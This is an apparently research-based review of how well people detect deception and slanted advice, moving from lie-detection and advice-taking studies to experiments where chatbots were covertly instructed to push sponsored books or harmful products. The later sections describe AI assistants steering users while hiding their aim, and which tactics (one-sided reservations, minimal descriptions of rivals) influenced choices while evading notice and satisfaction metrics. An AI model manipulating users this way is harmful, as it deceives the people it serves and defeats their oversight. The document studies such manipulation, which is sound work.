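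The evidence partly supports Street's prediction. Police officers, who often expect people to lie to them, tend to be biased towards disbelief, and Street cites several experiments in which other people showed the same bias when the context suggested that speakers would lie. Judges who could answer "unsure" also showed less truth bias than those who had to choose, as one would expect if some of the bias came from guessing. However, Levine says he has never found a bias towards disbelief in his own data, and Street concedes that making people suspicious sometimes only weakens their truth bias. Still, the examples of bias towards disbelief are hard to reconcile with the idea that people judging honesty must always lean towards belief.

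Experiments that ask people to decide whether somebody is lying don't refute the truth default itself, because those people have already stopped assuming honesty by default. Levine could also count the expectation of lies as a trigger for suspicion. Street objects that the list of triggers is open-ended, so almost anything that makes people suspicious can count as one, and the theory is hard to prove wrong. The thought-listing experiments are equally weak evidence against Street, whose account concerns how people judge honesty rather than how often they think about it. A better test would place people where lies are common, ask them nothing about honesty, and count how often they bring it up.

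Levine and Street disagree more clearly about whether suspicion takes mental effort. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, says it does. Street cites experiments in which people disbelieved statements as quickly as they believed them, and in which a demanding second task did not make suspicious judges significantly more trusting. This evidence favours Street. Both accounts still suggest that someone who uses an assistant with a good reputation is unlikely to become suspicious, because that user has neither a trigger for suspicion nor a reason to guess that the advice is slanted.

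### Would more distrust help?

Stel and colleagues argue that making people more distrustful can make them worse at detecting lies, so it may not be a good remedy if people rarely become suspicious by themselves. They asked 93 students to watch eight videos of people denying that they had stolen $100, half of whom had stolen it. Some students were told to squint while they watched, which had made people less trusting in a pilot study, and others were told to widen their eyes. On a seven-point scale of deceitfulness, the wide-eyed group rated liars at 4.22 and truth-tellers at 3.27. The squinting group rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars, at 4.15 and 3.27 respectively.

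In a second experiment, 54 students watched silent videos, and those told to squint again rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars (5.31 against 3.19). Students given no instructions about their eyes rated the two about equally. The squinting students also mentioned more false signs of lying when they judged truth-tellers. Stel and colleagues concluded that distrust had made people deliberate more and rely on mistaken beliefs about how liars behave.

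Levine doubts both the result and the explanation. Relying on useless cues should push accuracy towards chance, not far below it, and even training people to look for the wrong cues does not lower accuracy that much. He suspects that results like these depend on which few speakers happen to be in the videos, since some honest people look shifty and some liars seem sincere.

Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, answer that distrust is different from suspicion. A suspicious person is unsure about someone's motives, while a distrustful person expects them to be bad, so earlier experiments on suspicion may not apply to distrust. Stel and van Dijk add that hand movement, one of the cues, was misleading because liars tend to move their hands less, while people expect them to do so more. Hand movements were mentioned by 27.8% of the participants.

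One cue that most participants didn't mention seems too weak to explain such a large reversal. The second experiment had only about nine people in each of its six groups, and each participant saw just one of four videos, so an unusual speaker or two could have had a big effect. That explanation works less well for the first experiment, where both groups saw the same eight speakers and only the squinting group got them backwards. But the wide-eyed group was far more accurate than people usually are, which is another reason for caution. More recently, *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* (Bertram, Lalot and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence of a link between trust and judgments of truth.

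Levine thinks suspicion makes people better at recognizing lies and worse at recognizing truths, and that the two effects roughly cancel out when half of the statements are lies. In signal detection terms, suspicion changes the criterion and leaves sensitivity about the same. Suppose suspicion makes judges ten percentage points less likely to believe any statement, so that their accuracy falls from 61% to 51% on truths and rises from 47% to 57% on lies. Their overall accuracy stays at 54% if half of the statements are lies, but if only 7% are, it falls from 60% to about 51%. Out of 1,000 statements, they would then catch seven more lies and wrongly doubt 93 more truths.

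## What does relying on an advisor do to detection?

Unlike the judges in most lie-detection experiments, people who rely on an advisor get to know that advisor, act on the advice and sometimes see how it turns out. This experience builds trust, but it can also reveal that the advice is slanted.

### Discounting advice without detecting its slant

Psychologists measure reliance with the judge–advisor experiment. A participant, called the judge, estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities. The judge then sees an advisor's estimate and gives a final answer. The weight of advice is how far the judge moves towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two original estimates:

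weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the judge first says 100, the advisor says 150 and the judge settles on 115, the weight on the advice is 15/50, or 0.3. The weight is 0 if the judge ignores the advice and 1 if the judge adopts it completely.

Across 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, the average weight people gave advice was 0.39. Most judges would do better with a weight of about 0.5, because averaging two independent, honest and equally good estimates cancels some of the error in each. People may underweight advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the advisor's. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* proposes another explanation, that people bring a sensible habit into the laboratory from ordinary life, where trusting others too much can be very harmful.

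People treat advice from AI in much the same way. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants gave advice from a personal AI an average weight of 0.41 and advice from a human expert 0.44. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), people choosing pension portfolios mostly moved in the direction the AI recommended but still gave considerable weight to their first judgment.

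Underweighting advice limits the damage from a slant. Suppose a judge starts with an estimate of 100 and gives all advice a weight of 0.3. If an honest advisor would say 120 and an advisor on commission says 150, the judge ends up at 106 with the first and 115 with the second. The 30-point slant moves the final estimate by only 9 points. However, the judge also uses only 6 of the 20 points of useful information in the honest advice, and has not distinguished between the two advisors. An advisor who expects to be underweighted can exaggerate more. Detection would require the judge to give slanted advice less weight than honest advice.

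People somewhat adjust the weight they give to advice when they have information about the advisor's quality. In the same 129 sets of data, the average weight was 0.48 for advisors the experimenters described as good, 0.37 for those they described neutrally and 0.32 for those they described as poor, although the difference between the last two could be due to chance. If an advisor's commission is hidden, people don't get this kind of information from it.

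People have more trouble when they must judge the advice itself. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared two ways of combining human and AI judgments. In one, a person saw the AI's recommendation and decided whether to accept it. In the other, the person and the AI judged separately, and a second person broke any tie. The second method was more accurate in every dataset, which Berger and colleagues attribute to people's limited ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that access to AI advice made people less accurate but more confident.

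These averages are less informative about a choice between two hotels, because the traveller can't move 39% of the way towards Hotel A. Even when the advice is a number, people often choose either their own estimate or the advisor's. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 responses from 49 experiments in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*. Compromise was the most common strategy overall, but in some experiments people ignored the advice completely more often than they compromised. People may also be more open to influence on matters of taste. When judges knew nothing about the advisor's quality, they moved 55% of the way towards the advice on subjective or uncertain questions, but only 35% on questions with a definite answer.

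### Does knowing the advisor help?

Most judge–advisor experiments use anonymous advisors, but outside the laboratory people often take advice from someone they know. In 1986, Steven McCornack and Malcolm Parks argued that closeness can make people worse at detecting lies. As two people become closer, each grows more confident that they can read the other. This confidence makes them more inclined to believe each other, so they miss more lies. Researchers call this increased inclination "relational truth bias".

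Later tests partly support this account. *A Longitudinal Study of the Development of Emotional Deception Detection* (Morris, Sternglanz and colleagues, 2016) describes a 1992 study of romantic couples in which greater confidence was associated with more truth bias and lower accuracy. In a 1999 experiment, people said, truthfully or not, whether they found somebody else attractive. Their partners were less accurate than strangers at judging these statements and more inclined to believe them, especially when the truth was unwelcome. Parents are also more inclined to believe their own children than other people's, and are no better than chance at catching their lies.

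In an experiment by Morris and colleagues, by contrast, students told real feelings from faked ones more accurately in friends than in strangers. The experiment included 45 pairs of students who had been friends for about a month. One friend watched pleasant and unpleasant film clips on camera, showing their real feelings half the time and faking the opposite the other half. The other friend then watched that recording and one of a stranger, and guessed which reactions were real. Across the whole study, the guesses were right 61% of the time for friends and 48% for strangers. For an unbiased judge, 61% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.56, more than twice the usual figure for judging strangers' lies.

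Accuracy among close friends rose from 56% to 66% over the next five months, although a rise of that size could be due to chance. Among less close friends, it fell from 64% to 60%. When the researchers showed the judges the original recordings again, close friends were still only 56% accurate, so apparently their friends had become easier to read and the judges' own skill had not improved. People can't count on a broker who wants a sale, or an AI assistant that communicates only in text, becoming easier to read in the same way.

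Long acquaintance may also increase confidence more than accuracy. In *Examining the role of speaker familiarity and statement practice on deception detection*, Cash, Spenard and Russell (2024) had people judge the honesty of speakers they already knew, speakers they had become familiar with during the experiment, and strangers. Participants thought they were most accurate with the people they already knew. They judged these people more accurately than strangers, but no more accurately than the newly familiar speakers. They were also more likely to believe statements the speaker had practised, true or not.

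Trusting friends more than strangers is still reasonable. DePaulo and Kashy asked 77 students and 70 other adults to keep diaries of their conversations and lies for a week. People told fewer lies per conversation to those they were closer to, and more of their lies to friends were meant to help the other person. Lies to closer partners were also discovered more often. People can go wrong when they extend the same trust to an advisor who is friendly and familiar but earns money from their decisions. Closeness fairly consistently makes people more confident and more trusting, but its effect on accuracy varies across studies.

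### How people discover real lies

People mostly discover real lies later, through outside evidence. Park, Levine and colleagues found this in 2002 by asking students to recall a lie they had discovered. The students mentioned physical evidence, information from other people, confessions, and conflicts with something they already knew.

The pattern is less clear in *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?* (2020), where Sánchez and Masip asked 70 students how lies can be detected and then how they had detected lies themselves. Of the 26 who described a particular lie, 19% had mentioned evidence, confessions or other outside information in their general answer, but 73% did when explaining how they had caught the liar. However, 81% also mentioned the liar's behaviour, and behavioural clues still outnumbered the rest. The two sets of results are compatible if, as Novotny and colleagues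 argue, the liar's behaviour arouses suspicion and evidence then confirms it.

Studies that ask people to recall lies they discovered can't measure what share of lies people detect, because people can't recall the ones they missed. The findings may also apply poorly to slanted advice. If every sentence about Hotel A is true, no physical evidence will contradict it, and a friend who stayed there may honestly report having had a nice time.

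People judge speakers much more accurately when they have outside information. In experiments cited by Sánchez, people who had only the speaker's behaviour to judge by were 57% accurate, while those who also had information about the context were 75% accurate. In another comparison, accuracy rose from 51% to 76% when judges knew what the speaker stood to gain. For an unbiased judge, this second increase is equivalent to a rise in d′ from about 0.05 to 1.4.

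Ten Brinke and colleagues point out that a mistaken accusation can damage the accuser's reputation, which is another reason to wait for such evidence. But by the time it arrives, people have usually acted on the advice.

### Learning an advisor's intentions

Someone who takes advice repeatedly can also judge the advisor by results. Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues (2014) studied this in *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning*, using a game for 16 pairs of men. In each of 192 rounds, one man, the player, bet on whether a lottery would come out blue or green. A pie chart showed him the true odds, which ranged from 55:45 to 75:25. The advisor received a tip that was right 80% of the time, then held up a blue or green card as his recommendation. The player learned the result after every round, gaining a point if he was right and losing one if wrong.

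The experimenters set the bonuses so that the adviser would gain by helping the player at first and then misleading him once he reached 35 points. The adviser would earn his largest bonus if the player finished with between 35 and 50 points, and a smaller one if the player finished with between 95 and 110. The player needed more than 65 points for any bonus and more than 115 for the largest. Players knew from the start that the adviser had his own incentives and that these might change, but not what they were.

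Players won 73% of their bets. They could have won about 65% by always choosing the more likely colour on the pie chart, or 80% by following an adviser who always passed on his tip, so they got some value from the advice. They won 64% in a version where a blindfolded adviser drew his cards from decks that were either 80% or 20% accurate.

To see how players learned, Diaconescu and colleagues compared several mathematical models. One of the simplest is the Rescorla–Wagner model, in which trust moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result:

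new trust = old trust + α × (result − old trust)

The result is 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose α is 0.2 and trust starts at 0.9. Three wrong recommendations in a row reduce trust to 0.72, 0.58 and then 0.46. The model's weakness is that α never changes. A high value lets a player respond quickly to betrayal, but also makes him overreact when an honest adviser gives a bad tip.

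The model that fitted best, the hierarchical Gaussian filter, lets the speed of learning vary. It has three levels, which are whether the current recommendation is right, how inclined the adviser currently is to help (x₂), and how changeable his intentions are (x₃). The first two connections are:

probability that the advice is right = 1 / (1 + e^(−x₂))

variance of the change in x₂ from one round to the next = e^(κx₃ + ω)

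Here κ sets how strongly changeability affects learning, and ω sets the speed of learning apart from that effect. A player who thinks the adviser's intentions are unstable expects x₂ to move a lot between rounds, so he treats a wrong recommendation as a likely sign that they have changed, while a player who thinks they are stable puts it down to bad luck. In the best version of the model, players also acted less consistently on their beliefs when the adviser seemed changeable.

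Players differed greatly in how fast they adjusted. One man's estimate of the advice's accuracy rose to about 90% over the first 80 rounds, then fell quickly when the adviser turned against him halfway through the game. Another man, whose adviser used a similar strategy, also noticed the change but revised his opinion much more slowly. This player did not expect people's intentions to change much, and his adviser had behaved as he expected for half the game.

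Noticing bad advice did not always protect the player. Three advisers gave almost useless advice from the beginning, with only 56% of their recommendations correct. Their players rightly paid little attention to it, but then had only the pie chart to go on, and their scores stayed low. These three advisers were the only ones who won the largest bonus.

Charlton, Hauke and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Dynamics of Social Cognition*, had 43 people play 170 rounds of a similar game with recorded advisers, who were reliably helpful at the beginning and end but changeable in between. The best model this time added a personal baseline. Each player's view of how changeable the adviser was drifted towards that baseline, whatever the adviser did. Someone who generally expects steady intentions could therefore become less wary again while the adviser was still unreliable. As in the earlier game, players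 relied more on the pie chart than on the advice.

These games show that people can learn an adviser's intentions under very good conditions. The players knew that the adviser might mislead them, saw clear results after every round and had an independent source of odds. In the 2014 game, the experimenters also interrupted play eight times to ask whether the adviser was being helpful, misleading or uninformative, so that game tested whether people detect misleading advice when prompted to look for it.

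### How much feedback is enough?

The differences between advisors in the 2014 game were also large. The four most helpful gave correct recommendations 85% of the time, compared with 56% for the three least helpful. An advisor who slants advice more subtly is much harder to identify from results alone.

Suppose an honest advisor is right 80% of the time and a slanted one 70%. A client wants no more than a 5% chance of condemning the honest advisor and a 5% chance of clearing the slanted one. Using the normal approximation, the number of scored recommendations the client needs is:

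n = [1.645 × (√(0.8 × 0.2) + √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 200

The client should trust the advisor if at least 151 of the 200 recommendations are right. Collecting them at one a week would take nearly four years. A client who keeps a running score and stops as soon as the answer is clear enough would still need about 100 on average.

The number needed to tell a slanted advisor from an honest one depends heavily on how often the advisor slants the advice and whether the client knows where to look. The table gives this number for several slanted advisors, each compared with an honest one who is right 80% of the time.

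| Slanted advisor | Accuracy | Scored recommendations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Slants most advice | 50% | About 25 |
| Slants some advice | 70% | About 200 |
| Slants one recommendation in ten, and is right 30% of the time on those | 75% overall | About 750 |
| The same advisor, if the client scores only the slanted topic | 30% on that topic | About 8 |

The last two rows describe the same advisor. A client who knew that the advisor earned commission only on hotels could ignore the good advice about museums and trains, and judge the advisor after about eight hotel recommendations. A client who didn't know this would find it harder to notice the bad advice among the good.

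Even this calculation makes detection look easier than it is, because it assumes the client can tell whether each recommendation was right. A traveller who books Hotel A never finds out what a week in Hotel B would have been like. Economists call services credence goods when buyers can't judge their quality even after paying for them. Car repairs and medical treatment are standard examples. A driver whose car works again can't easily tell whether the garage needed to replace the part, and a patient who recovers may not know whether the treatment was necessary.

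### Advice that clients cannot check

Researchers can avoid this problem with an audit study, in which they send trained actors to an advisor with a case whose right answer they already know. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar did this with financial advisors in *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012). The advisors worked in the Boston area and served ordinary savers rather than the very wealthy, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Most Advisors Caught Failing Clients in Research Sting* (2012). Financial Advisor's *Advisors Often Work Against Clients' Interests, Study Says* reports that most of them earned fees from the products they sold, rather than from the size or performance of the client's portfolio.

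Some actors brought portfolios that reflected mistakes profitable for an adviser, such as chasing funds that had recently done well. Others brought portfolios that left the adviser little to earn, such as a well-diversified mix of index funds with very low fees. The advisers often encouraged the profitable mistakes. They also recommended actively managed funds with higher fees, even to actors who already had the low-fee, diversified portfolio. That recommendation is the most telling, because the adviser could not easily defend it as an improvement on a bad starting point.

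One objection is that many of the people in the audit were salespeople with little training in giving advice. The findings may therefore not apply to better-qualified advisers, but that doesn't help a client who can't tell the two apart. More importantly, the audit measured what advisers recommended, not whether clients noticed the slant. The actors knew what to look for, so their reports can't show how many real clients would have spotted it.

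The size of the loss suggests why many clients would not notice it. ideas42's *Redefining Suitable Financial Advice* (2018) puts the cost of conflicts of interest in the American investment industry at $17 billion a year, with returns about one percentage point lower for the individual client. If $10,000 grows by 5% a year instead of 6%, the client has about $26,500 after 20 years rather than $32,100. The adviser's statement shows the $16,500 gain but not the $5,600 lost to the lower return.

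## How often do people notice when an AI assistant steers them?

Experiments with AI assistants can measure how often ordinary users notice steering, which the audit of financial advisers could not. The researchers write the assistant's instructions, so they know which option it favours, and they can question users afterwards. The share of users who notice has ranged from almost none to about three in five, depending on how hard the assistant pushes, what users know about its motives and how the researchers ask.

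### Five versions of a bookshop

Salvi and colleagues ran their e-book experiment in January and February 2026 with Americans who read e-books at least once a week. Participants browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, averaging $7.40, and chose one to receive. The researchers later paid them the price of the book instead, but participants didn't know this when they chose. People who used a chatbot described what they felt like reading, and it replied with five books. The software had picked one of the five at random as the sponsored title, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

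About 400 people used each of five versions of the shop. Two versions only put sponsored books first, one on an ordinary search page and one in a chatbot that showed every book's standard catalogue description. In the other three, the chatbot wrote its own descriptions and had instructions to push the sponsored book. One of these chatbots did not mention the sponsorship, one disclosed it, and one tried to avoid arousing suspicion. Each chatbot ran on one of five leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

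| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Share of named books that were sponsored | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
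| Persuasive chatbot that hid its aim | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

The "reported bias" column gives the share of people who said they noticed bias in the recommendations. The detection score also depends on whether they named the right books, so for each group it is roughly the product of the two columns before it. For the persuasive chatbot, this is 0.223 × 0.801 = 0.179.

This score can overstate how much people notice, because it leaves out the books they overlook. A reader who saw four sponsored books and named only one of them would get full marks. The score can also understate it, since a reader who correctly sensed a slant but blamed the wrong book would get nothing. The yes-or-no answers are more useful for judging who notices at all.

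Only 22.3% of readers reported bias in the persuasive chatbot, which is low given how little it did to hide its persuasion and that readers could compare its book descriptions side by side. Its instructions told it not to mention sponsorship, but also to be explicit and persuade strongly. It used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often in descriptions of sponsored books than in the others, and descriptions of sponsored books were about 67 words longer.

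Some of the people who reported bias were probably suspicious by nature, since 10.7% of people with the neutral chatbot also reported it. Only 37.6% of the books that this neutral-chatbot group named were sponsored, compared with 20% expected from random guessing and 24.4% on the search page. A few of them may have noticed that sponsored books came first, but most seem to have suspected something other than the sponsorship, so it is reasonable to treat their answers as false alarms. On that basis, persuasion made only about 12 more people in every 100 report bias, while it made 34 more choose a sponsored book.

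### What it costs to hide a slant

The chatbot that hid its aim is the closest of the five to a subtle manipulator. Its instructions were to steer people without raising suspicion and to keep all the descriptions about the same length. Only 14.6% of its users reported bias, not reliably different from the 10.7% with the neutral chatbot. If we treat the neutral chatbot's rate as the false-alarm rate, concealment lowered d′ from about 0.5 to 0.2, which is also the figure for people judging whether strangers are lying. The two tasks are too different for the match to mean much, but in both, a person's answer is very weak evidence about whether anyone has misled them.

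Concealment also made the chatbot less persuasive. The share of users who chose a sponsored book was 34.4 percentage points higher with the openly enthusiastic chatbot than with the neutral one, but only 13.8 points higher with the chatbot that hid its aim. Concealment therefore reduced the chatbot's influence by about 60% and the extra reports of bias by about two-thirds. With either chatbot, at least three additional people chose a sponsored book for every two who became suspicious, and the actual ratio was closer to three to one. A company that earns a commission on each sale would do better with the openly enthusiastic chatbot, unless the few customers who noticed cost it a lot in complaints or lost business.

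A different method of concealment might reduce persuasion less. When the chatbot hid its aim, the gap in length between sponsored and other descriptions shrank from 67 words to 29. Of the linguistic changes, this one best accounted for the lost persuasion, so the instruction to keep descriptions similar in length may have caused much of the loss. Among people whose chatbot hid its aim, 50.6% of those who used Gemini 3 Pro chose a sponsored book, compared with 28.7% of those who used DeepSeek v3.2. Each group had only about 80 people, so the differences between models could be due to chance.

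### What the labels reveal about the question

In the version with labels, participants read a warning beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and they saw the word "Sponsored" beside each promoted book. More than half still chose a sponsored book. The 5.7-point difference from the unlabelled version was too small to rule out chance. The models promoted books no less strongly with labels than without, and occasionally a model presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

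Only 39.9% of these participants said they had noticed any bias, although the experimenters had told all of them about the promotion. Some presumably ignored the warning and the labels. Others may have seen them but considered sponsorship ordinary advertising rather than bias. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people noticed which books had labels without letting this affect their view of the chatbot's advice.

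If so, the question also missed some people who noticed a sales pitch in the unlabelled versions. A reader might have thought "it's really selling me this one" and still answered no, either because shops always sell things or because the book sounded good. The 22.3% is therefore best read as the share of people who thought the recommendations were biased, and the share who noticed some kind of sales pitch may have been higher. Even so, the labels did little to protect people, since their choices barely changed.

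### How many people changed their minds afterwards?

Of the 404 people who had used the ordinary persuasive chatbot, about 152 kept their book when first offered a dollar for it. After the researchers explained the scheme, 26 of these 152 took the dollar, while the rest, about five in six, still kept the book. Five people who had taken the dollar asked for the book instead. Among people who had used the search page, 10 of the 133 who had kept a book gave it up.

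Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had really convinced people, because they valued the books it pushed at least as much as other participants valued theirs. That is plausible for those who kept their books. But more than 60% of people in every version preferred one dollar to a book worth about seven dollars, so most participants can't have cared much about their choice. People might defend a choice of doctor or pension less readily after learning that a commission had motivated the recommendation, or more readily if they had already invested a lot in it.

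The explanation had an equally large effect whether or not people had seen the labels. The full explanation of the scheme therefore gave people information that the labels had not, or at least made them think about it.

### Why did most people notice in an earlier experiment?

In a smaller experiment, a far larger share of people noticed the steering. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) describes how 528 people in Britain chose between two novels by Haruki Murakami, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*, after talking for up to ten minutes to a shopping assistant that ran on GPT-4. The assistant had instructions to tell the truth about both books but subtly steer the person towards one of them. Afterwards, 61% said the assistant had been trying to influence their choice.

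In one conversation, a reader told the assistant that they liked fantasy and crime novels best. The assistant was supposed to sell *Norwegian Wood*, a realistic love story. It admitted that the other book, *Kafka on the Shore*, was closer to fantasy, but suggested that realism might make a refreshing change. When the reader asked about *Kafka on the Shore*, the assistant described it fairly, pointed out that it leaves mysteries unresolved and returned to the virtues of *Norwegian Wood*. The reader ended by praising the assistant's argument and thanking it for its help.

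This kind of slant is fairly easy to notice when there are only two books to discuss. In an average conversation, the assistant mentioned the favoured book about 15 times and the other about 9 times. Readers in the larger experiment saw five books at a time, and a new search brought up a different set with its own sponsored title, so they had less chance to see the chatbot return to the same book.

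Participants also knew more about the assistant's motives. To avoid deceiving anyone, the researchers told them in the instructions that the assistant represented a seller who wanted to sell some books more than others. Awareness of a motive to mislead is one of the triggers in Levine's truth-default theory, and participants had it before the conversation began. The labelled version of the bookshop gave a similar warning, and more people reported bias in that version than in any other.

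The wording of the question made a yes more likely too. Werner and colleagues asked whether the assistant "was trying to influence your choice towards a particular book", which describes salesmanship better than "bias" does. They also gave one participant in ten a bonus, which included £2 if the participant had correctly said both that the assistant was steering them and towards which book. Participants in the larger experiment had no such incentive to search their memories.

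Every participant in the earlier experiment talked to a slanted assistant, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare with the 61%. Werner and colleagues argue that they did not need a neutral version, because its effect on choices would have fallen between those of the two slanted versions. Even if that is true of choices, we still don't know how many people would have suspected a neutral assistant. d′ would be about 0.3 if 50% would have, and about 1.6 if 10% would have.

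Of the people who said yes, 96.3% correctly named the book that the assistant was favouring. If some had said yes on a hunch and then picked one of the two books at random, half of them would have been wrong. The 3.7% error rate therefore suggests that only about 7% of the yes answers were hunches. Most of the 61% had noticed which book the assistant favoured, although many may not have thought of this as an attempt to influence them until they read the question. False alarms are therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap between the two experiments. The simpler choice, the information about the seller and the payment for correctly answering yes are better explanations.

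### Did noticing protect people?

In the two-novel experiment, the share of participants who chose *Norwegian Wood* was about 36 percentage points higher when the assistant promoted it than when the assistant promoted the other book. Participants also found the promoted book about 19% more attractive. Both effects persisted among those who had noticed the steering. The effect on choices seemed stronger among those who hadn't noticed, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

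Many people who could later identify the steering had gone along with it, but the experiment can't show whether they would have resisted if they had recognised it in time. Participants chose their book before anyone asked about steering, and some may have recognised it only when they looked back. Whether people noticed may also have depended on how they behaved in the conversation. A reader who kept asking about the other book would have seen the assistant change the subject repeatedly, while one who agreed at once would have seen very little.

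The labelled bookshop is better evidence on that point because the warning was assigned at random and came before people chose. Those who saw it resisted barely more than those who didn't. But informing people is not the same as making them recognise manipulation, and readers have little reason to resist a sponsored book that suits them.

### Bad advice from an assistant that seems helpful

Choosing the wrong novel does little harm, so Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested assistants that pushed people towards clearly worse options, although only in imaginary situations. Their 233 participants, who spoke Chinese or English, each considered three purchases or three emotional problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling criticism at work. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The bad trackers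 included one that probably didn't exist, one over budget, and one that seemed cheap but needed a subscription.

Participants rated the four options, discussed them with an assistant running on GPT-4o, and then rated them again. The assistant had three versions. The neutral version tried to help. The manipulative version had a secret target among the harmful options and earned points for moving people towards it. The third version had the same target and a list of psychological tactics.

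| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to a harmful option, purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Moved to a harmful option, emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Found the assistant helpful, purchases | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Found the assistant helpful, emotional problems | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned an ulterior motive, purchases | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
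| Mentioned an ulterior motive, emotional problems | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases (35.8% with the neutral assistant and 62.3% with the first manipulative one), but the gap is still large. Moves to a harmful option include moves from one harmful option to another, and they happened fairly often even with the neutral assistant. The difference between the columns, about 30 points for both kinds of problem, therefore measures manipulation better than any single figure.

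Most people described the manipulative assistants as helpful. For emotional problems, people found the assistant with only a hidden aim almost as helpful as the neutral one. Users of the persuasive bookshop chatbot rated their overall experience at 4.16 out of 5, the same as users of the neutral chatbot, while users of the search page rated theirs at 3.85. A company that monitored only customer satisfaction would have seen no sign that one chatbot was favouring sponsors.

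Of the results from these experiments, the last two rows of the table come closest to showing what people notice without being asked. In a final survey, participants wrote about their impressions of the assistant, and Sabour and colleagues counted the answers that mentioned a hidden motive. The percentages correspond to 23 of the 154 people who had used a manipulative assistant (15%) and 1 of the 79 who had used the neutral one.

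Those figures give a d′ of about 1.2, well above the 0.5 for the persuasive bookshop chatbot. The estimate is very rough, since one more false alarm would have noticeably lowered it, and the harmful options may have been easier to spot than a sponsored novel. But the difference is plausible, because people who raise a suspicion unprompted have usually seen something specific, whereas people asked directly about bias also report vague doubts about honest assistants. Researchers who ask an open question may therefore identify fewer of the people who noticed something but get more trustworthy reports.

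### More tactics do not mean more influence

Giving the assistant a list of psychological tactics made almost no difference to how many people moved to a harmful option, but it may have made the steering easier to notice. For purchases, 11 of 38 people mentioned a hidden motive when the assistant had the list, compared with 5 of 38 when it had only a hidden aim, though a gap that size could be due to chance.

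Shen and colleagues directly examined the link between tactics and influence. In their experiment on everyday advice, a person might ask GPT-4o whether mental health apps help people, and rate the claim that paid mental health tools generally work better than free ones before and after the conversation. Some assistants had a harmful hidden aim, such as selling something or making the person depend on AI. Others had a hidden aim meant to benefit the user, or no hidden aim.

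Ratings moved by an average of about 16 points out of 100, some up and some down, and the median change was close to zero. The average includes the honest conversations, so it doesn't measure the effect of manipulation.

Among the automated scores that failed to track these changes, an overall rating of persuasiveness came closest. Its correlation with belief change was reliable but tiny (0.137), explaining less than 2% of the variation.

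Language models that predicted the change directly did better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. But the best model's predictions were wrong by about 14 points on average, compared with about 16 points for predicting that no one would change their mind.

The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues also found no consistent link between manipulative cues and influence. Its 10,101 participants lived in the United States, Britain and India and discussed public policy, finance or health. The model's influence varied by subject and was weakest on health.

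Across all three assistants in the study by Sabour and colleagues, people moved to a harmful option in 49.4% of purchases and 32.2% of emotional problems. It is hard to tell from these experiments why the rates differ. The researchers suggest that people trust AI more on financial matters because it seems objective. A simpler explanation is that participants had few opinions about the products, which were imaginary and had no brand names, while most adults already have views about how to treat a friend after an argument. If so, people would be easy to steer in any field where they know little, which includes many of the cases in which they need an advisor.

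Some of the chatbot's tactics in the bookshop were clearly associated with readers' choices. Readers were about 21 points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot expressed reservations about every book except the sponsored ones than when it treated all the books alike. The difference was about 19 points when it gave the other books flat, minimal descriptions, and about 12 when it tied the sponsored book to the reader's own tastes. Superlatives had no detectable effect, but nearly every conversation contained them, so there were few conversations without them for comparison.

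Salvi and colleagues measured how unequally the chatbot treated the books, while Shen and colleagues tested methods that mostly searched whole conversations for manipulative language. A chatbot can treat options very unequally in polite language by saying less about one of them. The models varied their tactics in response to each reader, so these associations may partly reflect which readers were easier to persuade.

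### Detection rates by how researchers asked

The table below lists the results roughly by how strongly the researchers prompted people to think about steering. Rates generally rise as the prompt gets stronger, but the prompt can't explain the whole increase because the experiments also differed in the task, the model and the strength of the slant. In the bookshop experiment, for instance, people answered the same question in all three persuasive versions, but the share who said yes ranged from 14.6% to 39.9%.

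| What users could do or had to answer | Experiment | Users of a slanted assistant who noticed | Users of a neutral assistant who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a report button at any time | Poonsiriwong and colleagues, hotel advice | Median user flagged 0% of manipulative messages | No neutral group |
| Describe their impressions in their own words | Sabour and colleagues, emotional problems | 8.1% and 9.7% | 2.5% |
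| Describe their impressions in their own words | Sabour and colleagues, purchases | 13.2% and 28.9% | 0% |
| Say whether they noticed any bias | Salvi and colleagues, chatbot that hid its aim | 14.6% | 10.7% |
| Say whether they noticed any bias | Salvi and colleagues, persuasive chatbot | 22.3% | 10.7% |
| Say whether they noticed any bias, after a warning and labels | Salvi and colleagues, labelled chatbot | 39.9% | 10.7% (no warning or labels) |
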